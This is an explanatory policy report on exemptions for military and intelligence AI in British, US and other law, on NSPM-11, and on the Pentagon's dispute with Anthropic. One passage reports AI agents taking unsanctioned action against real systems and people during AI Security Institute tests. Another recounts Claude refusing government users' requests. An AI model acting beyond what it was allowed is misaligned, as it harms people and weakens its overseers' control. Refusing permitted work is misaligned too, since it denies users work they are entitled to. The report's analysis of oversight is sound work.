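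Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The register shows no declaration by any signatory extending the treaty to its security services or armed forces.

### National AI laws and bills

Schwab and colleagues found recurring exclusions in their August 2026 survey, but these differ in wording and in kind. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024. Britain has no general AI statute, so the comparison below uses Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which governs how its intelligence services handle personal data.

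| Law or bill | What it leaves out | Type of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree | Purpose |
| Canada, AIDA (lapsed) | Federal government institutions, and anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | Entity |
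| Brazil, Senate text of 2024 | AI used solely for national defence | Purpose |
| EU AI Act | AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Purpose |
| UK, *Data Protection Act 2018* | Intelligence services, which follow a separate set of rules | Entity |

Canada's bill had the widest exclusion. It would have covered software that the defence ministry used to manage its payroll, and a contractor's product if the ministry directed the work. Ministers could also have added departments by regulation. South Korea's law uses a narrower test, but a presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies, so the executive has a large say in the scope of its own exemption. The Brazilian text does not mention intelligence work separately, so an intelligence agency would have to argue that its work counts as defence.

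The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers only civilian rules, since so many defence instruments are unpublished, but it shows why an exemption can matter less than it appears to. Outside the EU, it found no jurisdiction that requires a model's developer by law to evaluate the model, and only 22 percent of all the provisions it recorded were in binding law. In most of these countries, then, private developers have no more duty to evaluate their models than defence laboratories do. The exemptions would matter more if the countries adopted licensing or mandatory testing and kept their present exclusions.

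### The rules for Britain's intelligence agencies

Britain's three main intelligence agencies are MI5, which works mostly at home; MI6, which works abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Several laws apply to their use of AI, and most of the exceptions depend on who they are rather than what they are doing.

The UK's general data protection regulation and its special rules for police do not apply to the intelligence services or to anyone who processes data on their behalf, according to *Scope and key definitions*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. They follow Part 4 of the Data Protection Act instead. A law passed in 2025 also lets ministers bring a police force's joint work with an intelligence agency under Part 4.

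Under Part 4, an agency needs a lawful basis for using personal data and must meet extra conditions for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. It may not normally make a decision that significantly affects a person by automated means alone, but it may do so where another law requires or authorises the decision. The agency must also obtain data fairly and transparently, though this duty is easy to meet. If a law authorises or obliges a telephone company to hand over its customers' records, for example, Part 4 treats the agency as having met the duty.

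An agency can also set aside much of Part 4 when national security requires it. This exemption can remove most of the data protection principles, people's rights over their data, the duty to report a breach and the regulator's powers to inspect and enforce. The agency still needs a lawful basis. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is necessary.

While the Act was still a bill, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) objected that such certificates had no time limit, lacked transparency and could not be challenged. The final Act partly addresses these objections. The regulator publishes a record of certificates, and anyone directly affected by one can appeal to a tribunal. But few people are likely to appeal, because they would first have to suspect that an agency was processing their data.

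The Freedom of Information Act does not let anyone request information from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. The Equality Act requires listed public bodies in Britain to consider how their policies affect different groups, but the list does not include the three agencies. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty by not checking whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. An intelligence agency using the same software would not have to make that check under that duty, although the Human Rights Act still applies to it.

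Surveillance law constrains the agencies more. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they can use the most intrusive powers only with a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a senior judge serving as a judicial commissioner. The Act also covers bulk personal datasets, which are an obvious source of training data for AI models. These datasets hold information about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to an intelligence agency.

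In 2023 the agencies asked the government to loosen the rules on such datasets. They called the limits "burdensome" for training AI, according to a *Guardian* report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* (2023). Privacy experts and civil-liberties groups objected that the change would undo protections Parliament had introduced after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The agencies complained in particular about publicly available data. They had a case on this point, since they were more constrained than a commercial AI developer, which could use such data without a warrant.

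Parliament largely agreed with the agencies in 2024. An agency's head can now authorise the use of datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a judicial commissioner approves a category of datasets, the agency can add others of the same kind without fresh approval. Which datasets this covers depends on how broadly the agencies and the judges interpret "little or no reasonable expectation", especially for social media posts. AI can combine posts that reveal nothing individually into a detailed picture of someone's life.

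### Who inspects the agencies

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads the office that inspects the agencies' use of surveillance powers. The office's inspectors can see secret material. The judicial commissioners who approve warrants belong to the same office, and a Technology Advisory Panel advises it on how new technology affects surveillance and privacy. Separately, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the agencies.

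For several years MI5 knew of serious problems in how it stored and deleted surveillance data, but did not tell the judges who were approving its warrants. After MI5 disclosed the problems in 2019, the commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, concluded that it had undoubtedly handled data unlawfully and demanded more assurance than usual before approving new warrants. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled against MI5 in a case brought by Privacy International and the civil-liberties group Liberty. The inspectors acted firmly once they knew, but they had depended on MI5 to tell them. An AI model trained on surveillance data would be harder to inspect than a storage system, because deleting the original files does not remove what the model has learned from them.

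### What Privacy International found in 2026

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 after a year of research, sets out how the British agencies probably use AI and which laws apply. The likely uses it lists include translation, summarising documents, judging people's sentiments and profiling them. It concludes that the agencies can be exempted from safeguards in data protection, human-rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps.

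Some of these gaps come from the way AI systems work, not from any exemption. *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, Privacy International's summary of the findings, argues that existing safeguards fail because AI systems learn from vast amounts of information, retain it, and reason in ways people cannot readily follow. The group also suspects that agencies, which once used data to investigate known threats, may now search everyone's data to predict threats, a change it compares to replacing spearfishing with trawling. The report recommends stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

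Privacy International had to infer how the agencies use AI from speeches, procurement notices, leaked documents, police practices and the example of other countries, so most of its claims are about what the agencies are "likely" doing. Its legal findings are easier to check because the statutes are public.

The agencies have given a brief, more favourable account. According to an article by Privacy International, the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote in 2024 that their services used AI for summarising, generating ideas and finding "key information in a sea of data". They also described training AI to attack their own operations in exercises, to test whether those operations would stay secret. They acknowledged that they could not do this alone and relied on private companies. The British government helps fund such partnerships. In July 2025 it gave its National Security Strategic Investment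 Fund, which backs start-ups with dual-use technology, another £330 million over four years.

Privacy International's conclusion that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" is somewhat overstated. Warrants, judicial approval and inspection are guardrails, and commercial AI developers face nothing like them. But Parliament designed these controls for collecting and examining data, and they do not deal directly with what a model can do. The agencies also look more constrained than private companies partly because Britain regulates those companies so little. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report from September, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that it does not target the developers who create and shape AI systems. The committee wants dedicated legislation, and if Parliament passes it but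 exempts the agencies, their position relative to private companies could change quickly.

None of the British laws described here requires an intelligence agency to test whether a model will stay under its operators' control. The government has the expertise to run such tests at its AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models. In July 2026, the institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. GCHQ could ask the institute to test a model it had built or modified, but no statute requires it to.

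## US rules for the government's own military and intelligence AI

In the United States, the White House and the agencies have written most of the rules for their own AI, whereas Parliament wrote the special rules for Britain's intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets requirements for AI in civilian work such as tax collection and benefits, but not for national security systems. Those systems have separate rules, which President Biden created in October 2024 and President Trump replaced in June 2026.

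### The systems that civilian rules skip

Federal law defines a national security system partly by what it does. An information system counts if an agency or its contractor uses it for intelligence, codes and codebreaking, or military command, or as part of a weapon. Other systems count if they are critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless they do routine administration such as payroll or logistics.

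A system also counts as a national security system, whatever its purpose, if the government keeps it under the procedures for classified information. Agencies do much of the classifying themselves, so they have some influence over which of their systems the civilian rules cover.

In March 2024, OMB issued its first memorandum on the subject, M-24-10, which required agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, assess its likely impact and monitor it in use. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which puts such uses into one category, "high-impact AI", and keeps most of the safeguards, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Neither memorandum applies to AI that forms part of a national security system.

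Suppose the Department of Homeland Security uses one model both to rank applications for disaster aid and to search classified intercepts. M-25-21 requires the department to test the model for the first use. The second use falls under the national security rules, which have changed a good deal since 2024.

Both sets of rules come from the executive branch, but the civilian rules have a firmer legal basis. In a 2020 statute, Congress ordered OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so a president can rewrite the guidance but cannot lawfully eliminate it altogether. The national security memoranda rest mainly on the president's own authority.

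### The regime of 2024

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The White House published the detailed rules alongside it in a companion framework. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy-rights group EPIC, describes the framework's three layers: prohibited uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum risk-management practices.

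The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies had to keep humans involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had rigorously tested it and the estimates were overseen by trained staff. Some bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, such as unlawful discrimination, so they added little to existing law.

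High-impact uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. They also included some uses where the technology itself was dangerous, such as malicious software that could rewrite its own code without human oversight and spread.

Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system under realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. The agency also had to train the operators, keep monitoring the system and give staff a way to report misuse.

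An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground was broad, since almost any safeguard impedes operations in some way. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and to the president's national security adviser, neither of whom is independent of the executive.

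### Who could check compliance

Most of the people checking compliance with the 2024 framework worked for the agencies that had to comply. Chief AI officers oversaw the rules, privacy and civil-liberties officers advised on them, and agencies sent lists of their high-impact uses to the White House.

Inspectors general, congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's audit office, could still investigate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could also investigate, but only on counterterrorism matters. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. He also removed the board's three Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum.

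In October 2026, GAO published a report on the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI, which are separate from the 2024 framework. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always adhere closely to those guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons with target recognition. This is evidence against assuming that the military follows the rules it writes for itself, though it doesn't show that any of the projects is unsafe. It also shows that an outside auditor with access can find out whether the military follows those rules.

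### NSPM-11, section by section

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames previous administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dependence on single vendors. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which also ends the 2024 framework.

The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. It calls the defence secretary the Secretary of War because the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*).

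Section 2 of the memorandum sets out four policies, called pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff without delay. Under "adaptation", they are to use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers. If a commercial product doesn't suit the mission or its security needs, they may customise one or develop AI themselves. The memorandum doesn't require an agency that builds its own model to let anyone outside the government test it.

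The "assurance" pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. The definitions in Section 6 are sensible for anyone worried about loss of control. A controllable system, for instance, is one that people can monitor and correct. But the memorandum does not specify how controllable a system must be before an agency can use it.

The same pillar contains the rule on vendors, which followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose is easy to defend, because no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its software in a war. But if a company discovered after delivery that its model was concealing dangerous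 behaviour, it could warn the government but could not withdraw or alter the model on its own judgment.

Under "accountability", agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban leaves open what counts as lawful, and in secret programmes the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide.

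Section 3 orders agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policies in Section 2. The requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency head may allow exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one in writing within 30 days to the president's science and national security assistants.

The waivers in the two regimes therefore do opposite jobs, as the comparison below shows.

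| | Civilian agencies (M-25-21) | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | Risk assessment, realistic testing and internal independent review for high-impact AI | Testing, under methods that agencies had yet to standardise |
| What a waiver sets aside | A safeguard on the agency | A safeguard on the agency | The duty to end a company's contract |
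| Who learns of a waiver | OMB, and the public in summary | The agency head and the national security adviser | Two presidential assistants |

Section 3 also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce three documents. The first was a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The second was a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which OMB was to write with the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from agencies that use such systems. This policy should match M-25-21 as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". The third was a classified annex on sensitive issues.

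The governance policy matters most to the comparison with civilian agencies. If it included M-25-21's safeguards, much of the 2024 framework would return in a different form, but the qualification permits a policy with very few of them.

Section 4, on supply, orders faster procurement from several vendors, a plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range, and exchanges of data and models between agencies. Willing companies can get help protecting their models from theft. The Energy Department is to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission.

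Section 5 mostly covers staffing, including special pay for technical staff, a reserve of outside experts and a training curriculum. It also gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to write a strategy for managing AI risks and a standard set of testing methods. The White House reviews both before publication, and the testing methods are to be public only "where appropriate".

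Section 6 defines "AI incident response", including the response to technical malfunctions, but no order in the memorandum uses the phrase. A drafter may have cut a clause on incidents and left the definition in, or the annex may use the term. The public text does not require an agency to tell anyone when a model malfunctions.

Section 7 states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidential orders routinely include this provision, as did Biden's framework. A person whom an agency unlawfully watches with AI must therefore sue under the Constitution or a statute, not under the memorandum's ban.

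### The autonomous-weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had to rewrite, dates from 2012 and sets the rules for weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 2012 version required senior officials to conduct a demanding review of such a weapon unless it fell under an exemption, as cyber weapons did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that this version did not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it, although people often assume the directive does.

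The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive much of this review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition of an autonomous weapon essentially unchanged. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons programmes through the review process. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on development.

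The public also learned little about how the review worked in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that later that year officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would have to. Outsiders could read the procedure but could not tell whether it had ever stopped a weapon.

No published text of the 2026 revision had been found by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished it without releasing it. It is also unclear whether officials completed the governance policy on time, and the public would not see the classified annex in any case. The latest public version of the directive is therefore still the 2023 one.

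Proposals for the revision differ. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to cover all the software involved in finding and attacking a target, so that the rules no longer focus on the final drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions but wants them updated, not replaced. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the new directive could radically change how the United States uses AI in warfare.

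Members of Congress worried about the haste. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Soldiers might share this practical objection, because a badly tested autonomous weapon can attack its own side.

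### The argument over NSPM-11

EPIC thinks NSPM-11 removes protections without replacing them. It contrasts the framework's bans, high-impact categories and minimum practices with the memorandum's general promise to respect civil liberties, which gives little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

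The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. It presents the new memorandum as a way to give troops the best available AI with clear lines of responsibility, and describes civil liberties as non-negotiable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* praised the memorandum's call for updated military policies and more technical staff.

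The fact sheet's complaint about vendors has some merit, since an agency that depends on one company's model has little leverage in a dispute with that company. But an agency can buy from several firms and still keep its ban on profiling people for their speech, and the fact sheet does not identify which of the framework's safeguards had slowed anything down.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more measured. It notes that the memorandum keeps NSM-25's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops its layers of review before deployment. It rates the bans on censorship and unauthorised surveillance among the clearest such commitments in any US policy document on AI, but points out that the memorandum sets up no oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them, which leaves commanders and agency heads to police themselves.

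Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, give the memo mixed reviews in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both agree with the principle of human responsibility and say Congress has to be involved, but their concerns differ.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a government adapting to technology that it can't build itself. Under Biden's rules, frontier models went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. Nguyen considers this a serious attempt at assurance, provided the agencies build the means to verify what they are told. The change helps oversight because a contract can compel a company to cooperate, which a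 voluntary scheme cannot, but it also gives control of the testing to the customer, which wants the system to pass.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 weapons directive, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum's actual policy. He thinks an update to the directive makes sense, given how fast the technology is moving, but he has doubts about the people who would carry out the policy. A system that relies on human accountability works only if those in charge respect checks and balances, and Horowitz argues that this White House has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no constraints.

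EPIC and Horowitz disagree less than they seem to. EPIC compares the protections, where the loss is large, at least until the governance policy appears. Horowitz compares the broad approach, which under both presidents was to let the executive branch supervise itself. EPIC's comparison probably matters more to someone an agency might put under surveillance, while Horowitz's explains why the protections were so easy to remove.

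### Whether a rule the president can rescind is a constraint

NSM-25 lasted a little over nineteen months, and Biden was in office for fewer than three of them. Trump revoked it in one subsection of NSPM-11 and did not need a vote in Congress, a public consultation or a finding that the safeguards had failed. A later president could revoke NSPM-11, including its ban on unlawful surveillance, in the same way.

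Such rules still have some value. A presidential memorandum binds everyone below the president. An official who ignores it risks losing a job, and a colleague who objects to a project can cite it. Auditors can use internal rules as a standard, as GAO did with the Pentagon's guidelines. Before 5 June 2026, an analyst ordered to profile people for their political speech could have cited the framework in refusing. Now the analyst would have to rely on the Constitution and the memorandum's more general language.

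Executive rules can also last. The weapons directive has survived changes of party since 2012, including Trump's first term, although any defence secretary could have cancelled it. It probably lasted because the Pentagon found it useful. Commanders don't want weapons that attack at random, and the directive never banned a weapon they wanted. A rule that blocks something the leadership wants is much less likely to survive. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

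Exemptions can lead to loss of control over AI or to deliberate misuse by those at the top of government. A memorandum may do a fair amount to prevent loss of control, because presidents, generals and programme managers all want to avoid an accident, and a standing order to test models helps them do it. The risk is that they are in a hurry and overestimate their own tests. A memorandum offers almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because the person with the strongest motive to break the rule can repeal it first. Repealing a public rule at least attracts attention, but a president could change the classified annex without the public ever knowing.

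Only Congress can make rules that a president cannot revoke by memorandum, and it has made a few. It requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the weapons directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a later amendment on waivers under the directive. The same defence act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI and AGI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. These statutes mostly require the Pentagon to report on its rules or write new ones, and they specify little of what the rules must contain.

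The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The committee finished it on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the 2023 review process into law, require that people be able to intervene in or shut down autonomous weapons, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, replacing the lapsed ban in Biden's framework with a broader and firmer one.

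The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and its Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a Democratic bill. The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's efforts still left important gaps in civilian protection. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

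If a statute only orders the Pentagon to follow its own policy, the Pentagon can change what the statute requires by revising the policy. One Senate bill, S.4697, avoids this by referring to the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later revision would not change the bill's meaning.

Even a well-drafted statute depends on Congress finding out what the agencies do. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, the order also requires contractors to follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. The companies that supply the Pentagon's AI know much about how it behaves, and they are among the few sources on classified projects that do not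 work directly for the president.

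## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Where statutes exempt military AI and a president can rewrite the executive branch's own rules, a supplier's contract may be the only limit that comes from outside the government. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over two such limits. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached conflicting conclusions. By autumn, the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

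### What the contract forbade

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

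Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Once it had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic itself supplied this evidence, but the government did not rebut it. The bans therefore depended on military users obeying them, or on somebody telling the company about violations.

The Pentagon did not object to the bans at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

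### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", the wording that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made standard for AI contracts in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

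Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. But the Pentagon also cared about who would interpret a ban on these uses. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the executive had made the comment to a software vendor, that Michael had not identified any attempt to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

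On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

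On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

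### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials keep risky technology suppliers out of government systems. No administration had publicly labelled an American company a risk of this kind before. Section 3252 of the defence code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems. Section 4713, from a 2018 act on federal purchasing, is broader and refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

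| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one |

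In April, the D.C. Circuit's judges said that Anthropic risked only money, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed that risk against the prospect of a court managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active conflict.

Lin based her August judgment mainly on the First Amendment, finding that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. In their posts, they had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. Michael, in his four-page memorandum justifying the designation, had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had no power under section 3252 to forbid contractors from dealing with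 the company on unrelated work. The government had already backed away from that ban. Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave little weight to one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude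 and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. Officials had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and had acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called it "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

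The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same few days. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused a contract term and publicly criticised the government, so the timing is consistent with a response to either. Lin seems to have the better evidence on motive, because Michael counted press criticism as part of the risk in his memorandum. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure under a broader statute, and both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

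According to Fortune (2026), Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them. Katsas had made a related point in May, saying it mattered little that Anthropic could not alter the current Claude because the military would need a newer one within months. A supplier could train unwanted behaviour into its next model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to suppliers that accept all lawful uses. If the Pentagon cannot evaluate these models, the testing that NSPM-11 has since required of security agencies offers limited assurance, and the case for outside testers is stronger.

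On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

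In early December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain remained in force under the September ruling. Lin's judgment had struck down the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

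Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes but may not let them direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data.

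OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already sets for itself. If the rewritten directive on autonomous weapons requires less human control, so will the clause. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same regardless of the directive.

OpenAI's surveillance clause is more substantial, because it covers purchased data that the law may not protect. But the word "deliberate" could mean that the clause doesn't cover information about Americans that turns up in a search for something else. Amodei had raised this problem in his emails, warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Even so, the Pentagon appears to have accepted a limit from OpenAI that resembles one of the two it would not accept from Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute was about more than wording. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as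 "safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

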